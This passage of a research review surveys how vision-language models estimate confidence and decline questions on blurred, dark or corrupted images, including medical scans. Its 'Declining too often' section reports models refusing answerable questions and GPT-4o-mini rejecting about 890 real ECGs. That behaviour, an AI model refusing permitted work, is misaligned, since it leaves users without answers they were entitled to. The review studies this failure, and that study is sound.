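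The test was mild, though. Without a threshold, removing frames raised the error rate by less than 4 points, and heavier JPEG compression raised it by 0.6. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the threshold would still work on images where accuracy falls sharply. One reason for doubt is that internal confidence, which Ortiz measured with a different prompt, rose slightly when the frames were removed, from 0.870 to 0.876.

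### Asking the model to decline

A designer can also let the model decide when to decline. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) added a sentence to the prompt instructing the model to reply "unknown" if it found an image ambiguous. An earlier version, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), describes the experiments in detail. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and several Qwen models, sorted 1,000 photographs into ten everyday categories such as dog and automobile. The photographs had several levels of noise, blur, pixelation or blended-in patterns.

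Without the extra sentence, accuracy fell as the noise increased, although some of the larger models occasionally declined anyway. With it, the models declined more often at higher noise levels, and their remaining answers were much more accurate. Wang and Nalisnick call this near-perfect robustness in several settings. The result fits the fog experiment, in which small models often chose an option to decline, especially one that mentioned the unclear image. But the accuracy covers only the photographs that a model classified, so it doesn't show how many right answers the instruction prevented.

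The instruction barely helped with 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort galaxies by shape. The models were less accurate on galaxies that the volunteers disagreed about, but did not use the option to decline effectively. Wang and Nalisnick had the models describe each image 20 times and measured how much the descriptions varied. Descriptions of everyday photographs varied more as corruption increased, and more for photographs that a model declined to classify than for those it classified. Descriptions of galaxies varied no more when the volunteers disagreed about the shape. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models lacked the knowledge to recognise an ambiguous galaxy. An instruction that works on everyday photographs therefore needs a separate test in each specialist field.

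Newer commercial models also rarely decline unless strongly instructed to. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered some science questions with images so that nobody could answer them reliably. One of their two test sets has 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable questions. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable ones and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. A stronger instruction that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised these figures to about 42% and 37%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell by only 1 point for Sonnet 4.5 and 6.5 for GPT-5.

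A model that declines questions with faulty wording may still answer when the fault is in the image. With the stronger instruction and step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of the questions whose wording asked for something unavailable. It declined only 43.3% when the image was blurred, very dark or partly covered, and 26.2% when part of the image was masked or cropped away. The 43.3% figure comes from just 60 questions, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

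### How much can a system answer at a fixed error rate?

Accuracy among accepted answers can be misleading because a method can raise it by declining more questions. It is fairer to compare how many questions each method can answer at the same error rate. Two studies report this measure. One tests a different way to train the model, and the other tests a separate model that judges its answers.

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, changed the training. Ordinary training finds a single value for each of a model's weights. Variational training finds a mean and a variance for each, from which one can draw many slightly different versions of the model. Wieczorek and colleagues put every question to 64 versions and computed the confidence as

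$$c=\bar\mu-\bar\sigma$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average probability of the chosen answer and $\bar\sigma$ is its standard deviation across the versions. If the average is 0.95, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a confidence of 0.93, and one of 0.15 gives 0.80. Disagreement between the versions therefore makes the system more likely to decline.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, trained a separate model to judge answers. The answering model zooms in on the parts of the image it relies on and returns these crops with its answer. The judge, a small model with 4 billion parameters, then estimates whether the answer is right, whether the crops show the relevant region, and whether the answer fits the crops. The confidence is the sum of these three scores, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The judge doesn't need the answering model's output probabilities, so it works with commercial models.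 It was trained only on answers from an open model, Pixel-Reasoner, but also helped with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The table shows the share of questions that each system could answer within an error limit. For variational training, the baseline is the same model with ordinary training. For SIEVES, it is the better of two judges of the same size trained only to predict whether an answer was right. The last column shows what a perfect signal could achieve, calculated from the formula for the smallest share that a method must decline.

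| Method and model | Test | Error limit | Baseline | New method | Perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational, BEiT-3 large | Everyday photographs (VQAv2) | 1% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 79.7% |
| Variational, BEiT-3 large | Pairs of photographs (NLVR2) | 1% | 41.1% | 49.2% | 90.2% |
| SIEVES, Gemini 3 Pro | Fine detail (HR-Bench-8k) | 1% | 5.8% | 14.4% | 91.0% |
| SIEVES, Gemini 3 Pro | Deliberately hard questions (AdVQA) | 10% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 90.4% |
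| SIEVES, Gemini 3 Pro | Blind people's photographs (VizWiz) | 20% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 54.5% |
| SIEVES, o3 | Blind people's photographs (VizWiz) | 20% | 6.3% | 11.7% | 58.6% |

Both methods improve on their baselines but remain far below what a perfect signal could achieve. Some of the gain from variational training comes from running the model 64 times. Another technique, which randomly switches off parts of an ordinary network, reached 34.5% on VQAv2, also with 64 runs.

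Neither study corrupted its images. The VizWiz photographs are the closest to a test on degraded images, since many are blurred or badly framed. Even when allowed up to one in five of its answers to be wrong, Gemini 3 Pro with SIEVES could answer only 8% of the questions about these photographs. The results don't separate poor photographs from good ones, so it is unclear whether the judge responds to image quality.

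The shares in the table are also best cases, because each threshold is set using the test answers. In a more realistic test, Rodriguez and Rohrbach set a threshold on separate data and kept it for all five of their test sets. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −2 and a declined question 0, which corresponds to $C=3$ and $D=1$ in the cost rule. With o3, SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions and the judge trained only on correctness averaged 6.6. Both did better than declining everything, which scores 0, but the penalty for errors was much milder than in the example with $C=10$.

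### Comparing the whole image with a zoomed view

*EVADE* (Raiaan and Fahad, 2026) checks answers by zooming in, without extra training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first answers a medical question from the whole image. If its confidence is low, it picks the most relevant region and answers again from an enlarged crop. The system accepts the answer if the two answers match and confidence is high enough. If they differ, the model tries once more with both the whole image and the crop, and the system declines to answer if confidence is still too low.

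EVADE reduced the expected calibration error on all three test sets, for example from 0.317 to 0.173 on pathology images. Its decisions about when to decline were less useful. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, it answered 84.9% of 416 questions and got 66.9% of those right, while the unaided model answered all of them and got 70.7% right. These figures imply that EVADE gave about 5 fewer wrong answers than the unaided model, but also about 58 fewer right ones. It did better on the pathology images, where wrong answers fell from about 36 to 22 per 100 questions and right answers from 64 to 49.

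Zooming contributed little to these results. When Raiaan and Fahad replaced the chosen region with a random one, or had the model read the whole image again, the scores barely changed. They did not test degraded images, and enlarging a blurred region would not restore the lost detail.

### Declining too often

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, changed a model's internal activations instead of its instructions to make it decline unanswerable questions without refusing too many answerable ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active when LLaVA-1.6, an open model with 7 billion parameters, correctly declined, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. While the model processed a prompt, they strengthened the features linked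 to declining and weakened those linked to answering.

The table shows the results on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images.

| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Instruction to decline if unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Steering with the autoencoder | 31.5% | 50.3% |

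The instruction made the model almost useless on answerable questions. Steering was a better compromise, but the autoencoder added little to the simpler version. The unanswerable questions were unanswerable for reasons such as a mismatch between the question and the image. Hasanov and colleagues did not test corrupted images or report coverage at a fixed risk.

Having a second model check each answer can also make a system too cautious. When Madhusudhan and colleagues added such a check to Sonnet 4.5, the share of unanswerable science questions it declined rose from 1% to 83%. But its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 61% to 38%, and the reported rates imply that it declined about half of them. With a penalty of $C=10$ for an error and $D=1$ for declining, the check reduces the average penalty on this test from about 6.7 to 2.1, although declining every question would reduce it to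 1. If every question were answerable, the check would lower the average penalty only when the penalty for an error was more than about 1.8 times the penalty for declining.

Needless refusals also make the justified ones harder to notice. Wang and Nalisnick gave models 1,000 real electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and 500 images of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but these made up only 36% of its rejections, so it also rejected about 890 of the real ECGs. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because the prompt allowed "unknown" for an ECG the model could not classify. But Qwen2-7B rejected nearly all the random lines and almost none of the real ECGs.

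If one upload in twenty were not an ECG, about 94% of GPT-4o-mini's rejections would be of real ECGs. Users would then have good reason to ignore all of its rejections, including the few correct ones.

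## Which methods make the reported uncertainty more reliable?

Confident errors and needless refusals both happen when a model's confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones poorly. Most remedies recalculate that signal or retrain the model to produce a better one. A few change the image or add other evidence, which matters because no calculation can recover information the camera didn't record, as when the frame is black.

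### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling is the cheapest remedy. A model computes a score $z_k$ for each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them by a constant $T$:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 evens out the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. The designer chooses the $T$ that fits best on held-out questions. For a single confidence number $c$, the equivalent step is to divide its log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, by $T$.

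Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.50 on clean food photographs and applied it unchanged to degraded ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs and from 0.107 to 0.002 under mild compression. In severe low light, it rose from 0.650 to 0.756.

These figures are what one would expect for Qwen2-VL's stated confidence. That confidence was about 0.90 on clean photographs, where 99% of the answers were right, so the model was slightly underconfident. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds and raises 0.90 to 0.988, close to the actual accuracy. On dark images, the same step raises 0.87 to 0.98, although only 22% of the answers were right.

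A temperature fitted on dark photographs would not solve the problem, because it would change confidences of 0.87 and 0.90 almost identically and make the model underconfident on clear photographs. No temperature could lower 0.87 below 0.50, because dividing positive log-odds by a temperature leaves them positive. Rescaling a single confidence number also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the error-detection AUROC doesn't change.

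### Methods that need no training

In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared methods that can be applied to an existing model without further training. They tested twelve open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on five benchmarks of ordinary images. In the table, "coverage" is the share of questions a system could answer while getting at most 20% of those answers wrong, and "cost" is the number of model runs per question.

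| Method | Cost | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, long answers | AUROC, all | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 28% |
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 22% |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 36% |
| Self-check | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 45% |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 41% |
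| Altered images and questions, 10 samples | 11 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 46% |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the table uses the highest value in each answer. Seifi and colleagues generated answers at a low temperature, which puts nearly all the probability on one token and makes the entropy uninformative in most cases. A second run at temperature 1 makes it much more informative for short answers.

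In the self-check, the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true". This method's AUROC rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest. Stated confidence had no such advantage, since 80.7% of the readable replies gave the maximum value.

Repeated sampling works badly when answers are short. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, ten sampled answers fell into only 1.4 groups by meaning on average, so semantic entropy was often zero. Kernel language entropy measures how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups. It had the best overall AUROC of any single method, but used eleven times as much compute as a plain answer.

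Altering the image and question between samples did not consistently improve on plain sampling. A related method, VASE, compares answers to the original image with answers to a noisy copy. With five samples, it reached an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.68 for semantic entropy. In Ta and colleagues' example, small alterations revealed that the "pouch" answer was doubtful, but they may help little with the worst images, because a black frame is still black after a small shift or blur, and a model with a default answer can repeat it every time.

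Seifi and colleagues got the best results by choosing the method based on answer length. They used token entropy at temperature 1 for answers of up to five words and the self-check for longer ones, and flagged any question that the model declined in an extra run. This raised the AUROC to 0.79 for three runs, but coverage was only 48%, while a perfect signal would allow about 76%. They also tried a more flexible correction than temperature scaling, which left every method with an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

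Some scores measure how much the image contributed. VAUQ, which Seifi and colleagues describe but did not include in their main comparison, measures how far the image reduces the model's uncertainty. In its simplest form, the idea is

$$\Delta=H(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-H(\text{answer}\mid\text{image, question})$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. If a model is evenly split among four dishes without the photograph and 97% sure with it, $\Delta$ is about 1.2. If the photograph is unreadable and the model stays evenly split, $\Delta$ is 0. However, MedGemma gave the same diagnosis for all 346 black skin images. If a black frame makes a model more certain than no image at all, $\Delta$ is positive and the score counts an empty picture as evidence.

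### Combining several signals

A designer can also combine internal and stated confidence. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, calculate five features for each multiple-choice answer: the log-odds of the internal confidence, the log-odds of the stated confidence, a measure of how well the two agree, the gap between the two most probable options, and the negative entropy over all options. They then estimate the probability that the answer is right as

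$$\hat q=\sigma\Bigl(b+\sum_{j=1}^{5}w_j\phi_j\Bigr),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\phi_j$ are the features, and the weights $w_j$ and constant $b$ come from a set of questions with known answers. A final adjustment to $b$ makes average confidence equal to average accuracy. The method needs only one run of the model, and Dang and colleagues report a lower ECE than with either signal alone.

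Two parts of this method could fail on badly degraded images. The adjustment assumes that accuracy will be the same as on the calibration questions. The agreement feature raises the estimate when both signals are high, but in Ferdous's darkest photographs both stayed high while accuracy fell sharply.

*FUSE* combines uncertainty about the input with diversity among the answers, in three steps:

1. An image-text encoder normally turns the picture and the question into one vector each. FUSE trains an add-on that replaces each vector with a probability distribution. The wider the distributions, the larger a statistic $s$, which gives a first estimate of the uncertainty $u$ with mean $m_0=\alpha_0+\beta_0 s$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$.
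2. The model answers the question $n=50$ times. FUSE takes an internal vector for each answer and computes $\tilde V$, the logarithm of a determinant that grows as the vectors spread out. Less probable answers count more.
3. FUSE assumes that $\tilde V$ is normally distributed around $a+nu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and combines the two sources with Bayes' rule:

$$m=w\,m_0+(1-w)\,\frac{\tilde V-a}{n},\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+n^2\sigma_0^2}$$

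The result $m$ is a weighted average of the estimate from the input and the estimate from the answers, with less weight on the less certain estimate. The final score is $m$ plus a multiple of its standard deviation. In tests with LLaVA-v1.5-13B on three benchmarks of ordinary photographs, the score's AUROC was 0.883, 0.761 and 0.796, compared with 0.840, 0.712 and 0.757 for semantic entropy.

Most of this performance comes from the diversity of the answers, which alone gave 0.853, 0.746 and 0.763. The input statistic alone gave 0.322, 0.230 and 0.283. Values this far below 0.5 mean that the model tended to be right when the statistic indicated high uncertainty, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The fitted slope $\beta_0$ can be negative, which may be why the statistic still helped when combined with answer diversity. But these results only weakly support the idea that FUSE measures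 ambiguity in the picture.

FUSE also fails when the model repeats a mistake. When asked how many calories a meal contained, the model answered "1000" every time, and the uncertainty score was only 0.10, although the recorded answer was 950. FUSE would fail in the same way if a model gave one default answer to every unreadable image.

### Training the model to lower its confidence

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, trained models to state lower confidence when the relevant object is hard to see. For a question about a steak, their software finds the steak and adds noise to it while leaving the plate clear. The number of noise steps depends on the confidence $c$, in percent, that the model should learn to state:

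$$T_c=T_{\max}\left(1-\frac{c}{100}\right)$$

The model first learns to reproduce $c$ for each altered image. A second round of training teaches it to prefer $c$ over $100-c$, for example 80 over 20 for a lightly altered object.

On the hardest version of POPE, a benchmark about which objects are present, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.477 to 0.395 for Qwen2-VL and from 0.185 to 0.129 for InternVL2. An ECE of 0.395 is still poor, possibly because the training target describes the amount of noise, not the chance of being right. For example, a large steak may be easy to recognise under noise that the formula labels as 50% confidence. The benchmark images were not degraded, so the results don't show whether the models learned to respond to a poor photograph.

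Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, did test on degraded images. During training, the model answers each question eight times with a clean image and eight times with a corrupted copy. It loses reward if its confidence does not fall enough:

$$\ell=\max\bigl(0,\;c_{\text{corrupted}}-c_{\text{clean}}+m+\alpha s\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the severity of the corruption, $m$ is the minimum drop and $\alpha$ sets how much the drop should grow with severity. Another penalty applies when a wrong answer's confidence is close to or higher than that of a right answer to the same question.

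The training images had severities of 0.2 to 0.6, and the test images went up to the maximum of 1.0. Across three open models, the penalty for corrupted copies substantially reduced calibration error and left accuracy about the same. Adding the second penalty gave the best calibration overall. These results are the most direct evidence that training can make stated confidence respond to image quality, although the test used the same eight types of corruption as the training. The penalty also pushes confidence down when the damage doesn't affect the answer, such as when the question is about the colour of a blurred car.

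Zhao and colleagues found that adding noise to the whole image did not improve calibration, but Cui and colleagues did improve calibration by corrupting whole images. The two studies used different training methods and different tests. Whole-image corruption may improve calibration only on degraded images, which Zhao and colleagues did not test on.

A lower ECE after training doesn't prove that a model bases its confidence on the evidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined *VL-Calibration* (2026), a method that trains separate confidence scores for what the model sees and how it reasons. One model trained this way had an ECE of 0.081. When Yang and colleagues replaced a smaller version's written description of the image with a different one, its confidence stayed nearly the same in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% before training.

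The image was still available, so the model may have reasonably relied on it instead of the description. But replacing the answer itself also left confidence nearly the same in 78% to 89% of cases, which is harder to justify. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question. If so, its calibration could fail on a degraded image of an otherwise easy question.

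### Checking the image and getting more evidence

An image-quality gate measures properties such as brightness, sharpness or the share of pure white pixels, and rejects a poor image before the model answers. It works with any model and doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Ferdous recommends such a check for systems that may receive very dark photographs, but did not test one.

In Ferdous's first study, a gate that rejected only the 100 darkest photographs would have prevented about 78 of Qwen2-VL's 143 errors and withheld 22 right answers. For the larger model in the follow-up, the same gate would have prevented 20 errors and withheld 80 right answers. A threshold on that model's internal confidence also prevented all 20 errors but withheld only about 41 right answers. A fixed gate is therefore most useful for a weak model whose confidence stays high on bad images, and it withholds more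 right answers as the model improves.

Unless it is designed to consider the question, a gate can also reject a blurred photograph that would still answer it and accept a sharp one in which glare hides the decisive detail. Saxena and colleagues found that visible severity is a poor guide to lost accuracy, which suggests setting the limits by testing the model itself. Eye-screening systems already use gates of this kind.

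Asking the user for another photograph can provide evidence that the first one lacks. If random hand movement makes one photograph in five too blurred to use, two independent attempts both fail only 4% of the time. If the room is dark, the second photograph will probably fail too, unless the system also tells the user to turn on a light. Asking also takes too long for a system driving a moving car.

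A second type of sensor can help when the conditions are the problem. Radar, for example, doesn't need visible light, although whether cars should have it is disputed. Disagreement between sensors can also serve as a warning. The extra sensor costs money, and it helps only if it can detect what the question is about, so radar would not help with reading a road sign.

### Restoring the image first

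Restoration software removes noise, blur or fog before the image reaches the model. It cannot add evidence about the scene, because its only evidence is the degraded image. It can make the remaining evidence easier for the model to use, or fill gaps with details typical of the software's training data.

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that restoring degraded images recovers only part of the lost accuracy and sometimes lowers accuracy. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The model scored 77.9% on the clean images.

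| Degradation | Degraded image | Restored image |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| Motion blur | 61.4% | 70.3% |
| Defocus blur | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Snow | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Fog | 73.7% | 73.6% |

Restoring the images recovered more than half of the loss from motion blur but none of the loss from defocus blur. On MathVista, which has many diagrams, restoring noisy images lowered LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score from 24.2% to 17.2%.

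*Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* reports similarly mixed results for images and questions that both contained errors. For three of five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, correcting only the question worked best.

Generative restoration also risks changing an object or adding a texture that was never there. *VHA* (2026) explains that many different sharp images could have produced the same low-resolution one, and generative software picks a plausible one. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) shows a number plate on which the software turned "GQB" into "608". That example is hand-picked, and the same paper notes that most such inventions don't change what a scene means, but a plate number has to be exactly right.

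*TGSR* (2026) found that most restoration models recovered large text that was still readable in the poor image, but invented more when the text was unreadable, which is when help is most needed. Brightening can also introduce false details. In *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a generative model made a dark scene visible but changed some of what it showed.

When a vision-language model receives only the restored plate, its input shows three sharp characters. High confidence would be reasonable for that image but not for the real plate, because the restoration has hidden the uncertainty. A quality gate placed after the restoration may also miss this. *Hallucination Score* (2025) notes that quality measures without access to the original miss invented details that look good. Any gate should therefore check the original image.

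None of these studies tested whether restoration raises confidence in wrong answers, since those that ran restored images through vision-language models measured only accuracy. A designer could test this by generating several restorations of the same image and comparing the answers. If one restoration shows "608" and another shows "GQB", the system should decline to answer.

*CLEAR* (2026) lets the model decide whether to generate a restored image when damage hides critical evidence. Its instructions for writing training examples include the clean picture and the right answer, and require an explanation of what the generated image reveals. A model trained this way could learn to treat generated detail as evidence.

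### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers for each image, using a single cut-off to decide which answers to include. To set the cut-off, the designer takes $n$ held-out images and computes, for each one, one minus the probability the model gave the right answer. For lists that contain the right answer 90% of the time, the cut-off $q$ is the $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of these values. The list for a new image then contains every answer $k$ with $1-p_k\le q$, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$. The method's guarantee failed when Sharma and Dutta moved from photographs to sketches.

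The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new image could just as well have been one of the held-out images. This assumption fails for a dark photograph if the held-out images were clear. Suppose that $q$ is 0.60, so the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.40. If the model assigns a probability of 0.85 to the wrong dish in a dark photograph and 0.05 to the right one, the list contains only the wrong dish, which makes the model look certain. A separate cut-off for each level of image quality could help, but the designer would need enough labelled images at every level.

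FUSE's limit on the error rate depends on a similar assumption, and the guarantee is loose even when that assumption holds. With 500 held-out questions, at least 250 of them answered, and a target error rate of 20%, the formula guarantees with 95% probability only that the true error rate is below about 34%.

### Comparing the methods

The last column of the table covers only evidence about confidence on severely degraded images.

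| Method | Access needed | Cost | Evidence on severely degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Confidence values, labelled examples | Almost none | Increased ECE in severe darkness (Ferdous) |
| Token entropy or self-check | Output probabilities | 2 runs | None in Seifi and colleagues' main comparison |
| Repeated sampling, with or without altered images | Text replies are enough for some versions | 6 to 11 runs | None in Seifi and colleagues' main comparison |
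| Combined internal and stated confidence | Option probabilities, labelled examples | 1 run | None; ordinary benchmarks |
| FUSE | Encoder and internal vectors, labelled examples | Training an add-on, 50 answers per question | None; ordinary benchmarks |
| Training with noise on the object | Model weights | Two rounds of training | None; ordinary benchmarks |
| Training with clean and corrupted pairs | Model weights | Reinforcement learning, 16 answers per training question | Lower calibration error (Cui and colleagues) |
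| Image-quality gate | The image | Very low | Recommended but not tested (Ferdous) |
| Another photograph or sensor | A user or extra hardware | Time or equipment | Not tested in these studies |
| Restoration | The image | One or more extra networks | Accuracy measured, confidence not |
| Conformal prediction | Answer probabilities, labelled examples | Very low | None; guarantee failed on sketches (Sharma and Dutta) |

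## Do medical models recognise a scan or photograph they cannot read?

Medical images degrade in some ways that everyday photographs do not, because a computer calculates many of them from measurements. A CT scanner works out a cross-section of the body from X-ray readings taken at many angles. If there are too few angles, streaks run across the image. An MRI scanner records a scan as a set of wave patterns. If it skips some of them to save time, or if the patient breathes at the wrong moment, faint copies of the anatomy can appear in the wrong place. These artefacts can hide real structures, as blur does, but they can also add false ones that look like tissue.

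Medical images can also have more familiar faults. A lower X-ray dose protects the patient but gives the detector fewer photons. Relative noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the photon count, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the relative noise. Microscope slides can have air bubbles, folds, stray blood cells or lumps of stain. Photographs of the skin or retina can be out of focus or badly lit. Compression can remove fine texture when a hospital sends an image elsewhere, and a doctor who photographs a screen with a phone adds glare and tilt.

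### Forty models on degraded scans

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on 24,894 multiple-choice questions about medical images. The questions cover seven imaging types (MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound, skin photographs, tissue slides and endoscopy) and 18 kinds of degradation. The images are clean, mildly degraded or severely degraded.

Radiologists set the severity levels, so the levels have a clearer meaning than the 1 to 5 scale of most benchmarks. For each kind of degradation, three radiologists viewed a continuous range of strengths and marked the point up to which the diagnostic features stayed intact (mild) and the point at which a diagnosis was difficult but still possible (severe). They also reviewed the questions and discarded about 8.3%, including any whose image was too damaged to contain diagnostic information.

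The table shows average accuracy, calculated from the results for each model.

| Models | Clean | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 commercial | 65.9% | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| 21 open, general-purpose | 58.6% | 57.3% | 52.8% |
| 10 medical | 63.7% | 62.5% | 57.9% |
| All 40 | 61.5% | 60.4% | 55.7% |

The models with medical training lost as much accuracy on damaged images as the others. The average loss was 5.8 points and the largest was 8.6. These losses are too small for the "cliff effect" that Liu and colleagues describe, in which models tolerate mild damage and then collapse. Accuracy did fall more between mild and severe damage than between no damage and mild damage, but the levels of damage have no common scale, so the step from mild to severe may simply be a larger increase in damage.

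Artefacts specific to CT, MRI and tissue slides did the most harm, lowering accuracy by an average of 5.4 points over the two degrees. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn little about these artefacts because everyday photographs don't contain them. Changes in brightness and contrast lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. The "motion" category also did more harm than noise or blur, but its name is misleading because the image is simply rotated in 2,718 of its 2,992 questions. Rotation removes little or no information, so the models were struggling with an unfamiliar view, as they did with the upside-down photographs in Saxena and colleagues' benchmark.

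### Confidence measured by repetition

Liu and colleagues did not ask the models for a confidence number or use their output probabilities. They asked each question ten times with random sampling switched on and measured how well the answers agreed. The confidence $C$ is one minus the normalized entropy that Bench-C uses, computed here from the shares of the ten answers, so identical answers give 1. The gap between average confidence and accuracy, which they call the calibration shift, is

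$$\Delta=\bar C-\text{Acc}$$

The shift was positive for every model at every degree of degradation, and it grew as the images got worse. In one example, a model found a liver lesion on a clean CT scan. When the scan had streaks from missing angles, the model reported with similarly high confidence that there was no lesion, although the lesion was still visible.

$C$ is not the probability of being right. If a model answers a four-option question correctly seven times out of ten and gives the same wrong answer the other three times, $C$ is 0.56 rather than 0.70. With four options, $C$ can never be higher than the share of the most common answer. The measure therefore tends to understate confidence, and the positive shifts probably reflect real overconfidence.

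Liu and colleagues show the increase in overconfidence only in a chart, so its size is harder to tell. Average accuracy fell by 5.8 points between the clean and the severely degraded images, so average overconfidence can have grown by more than about 6 points only if the models' answers became more consistent on the degraded images. If overconfidence is large on severely degraded images, most of it was probably already there on the clean ones.

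### Is it a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Liu and colleagues call this pattern the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the tendency of people with little ability to overestimate it. They define it in two ways. Within one model, the effect occurs when accuracy is lower on severely degraded images than on clean ones and the calibration shift is at least as large. Substituting the definition of the shift gives

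$$\Delta_{\text{severe}}\ge\Delta_{\text{clean}}\iff \bar C_{\text{clean}}-\bar C_{\text{severe}}\le \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{severe}}$$

This means that confidence falls by no more than accuracy does. The definition therefore includes models whose confidence matches their accuracy. For example, a model whose accuracy and confidence both fall from 80% to 70% has a shift of zero on both sets of images but still meets the condition.

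Between models, the effect means that a less accurate model has a larger shift. This is partly arithmetic, because the shift is confidence minus accuracy. If two models both have a confidence of 0.9 but accuracies of 50% and 70%, their shifts are 0.4 and 0.2. The same pattern will tend to appear whenever models differ less in confidence than in accuracy.

The label therefore adds nothing to the finding that confidence falls less than accuracy. It also suggests that the models misjudged their own ability, although nobody asked them to assess it.

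MedQ-Deg also cannot show whether a model recognises an unreadable scan. The radiologists removed the unreadable images, and the prompt required a single-letter answer, with no option to decline. A good reader should usually answer questions about the remaining images. The benchmark shows that models are too consistent in their mistakes on difficult but readable images.

Liu and colleagues compared models' results on simulated damage with their results on 2,000 questions about images with real degradation. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both. This supports using the benchmark to compare models' accuracy, but the comparison did not cover their confidence.

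### Good calibration at one hospital may not last at the next

When a model moves to another clinic, the image quality, camera, staining method and mix of patients all change. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) measured how these changes affect calibration in CLIP and related medical models. Those models don't write text, so the results don't apply directly to models that do.

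Sharifdeen and colleagues lightly tuned the models on retinal photographs, tissue slides or chest X-rays, then tested them on images from the same dataset and from others. The expected calibration error (ECE) was higher on the other datasets in all 12 combinations of model and imaging type, rising on average from 0.067 to 0.195. For BioMedCLIP on retinal photographs, it rose from 0.039 to 0.151 while accuracy fell from 67% to 59%. Calibration can worsen even when accuracy improves. On another set of chest X-rays, MedCLIP's accuracy rose from 66% to 79%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.24 to 0.29.

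The main experiments did not add blur or noise, and a different mix of diseases can upset calibration even when every image is sharp. Still, the results suggest that a confidence threshold set at one hospital may be unreliable at another. In 30 comparisons, the correction methods that gave the best calibration on the original dataset were no more likely than others to be best on a new one. Sharifdeen and colleagues' own training method had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 cases on the original data, but in only 4 of 12 on new data.

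*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) tests models of the same kind on damaged images. Its benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven corruptions at five severities to blood-cell images, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and cross-sections of the retina. The corruptions imitate common faults, such as motion blur from a moving patient and pixelation from poor resizing. The paper reports that existing medical models lost a great deal of accuracy. The benchmark's scores are based on error rates and do not include confidence.

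### Can a model judge the image itself?

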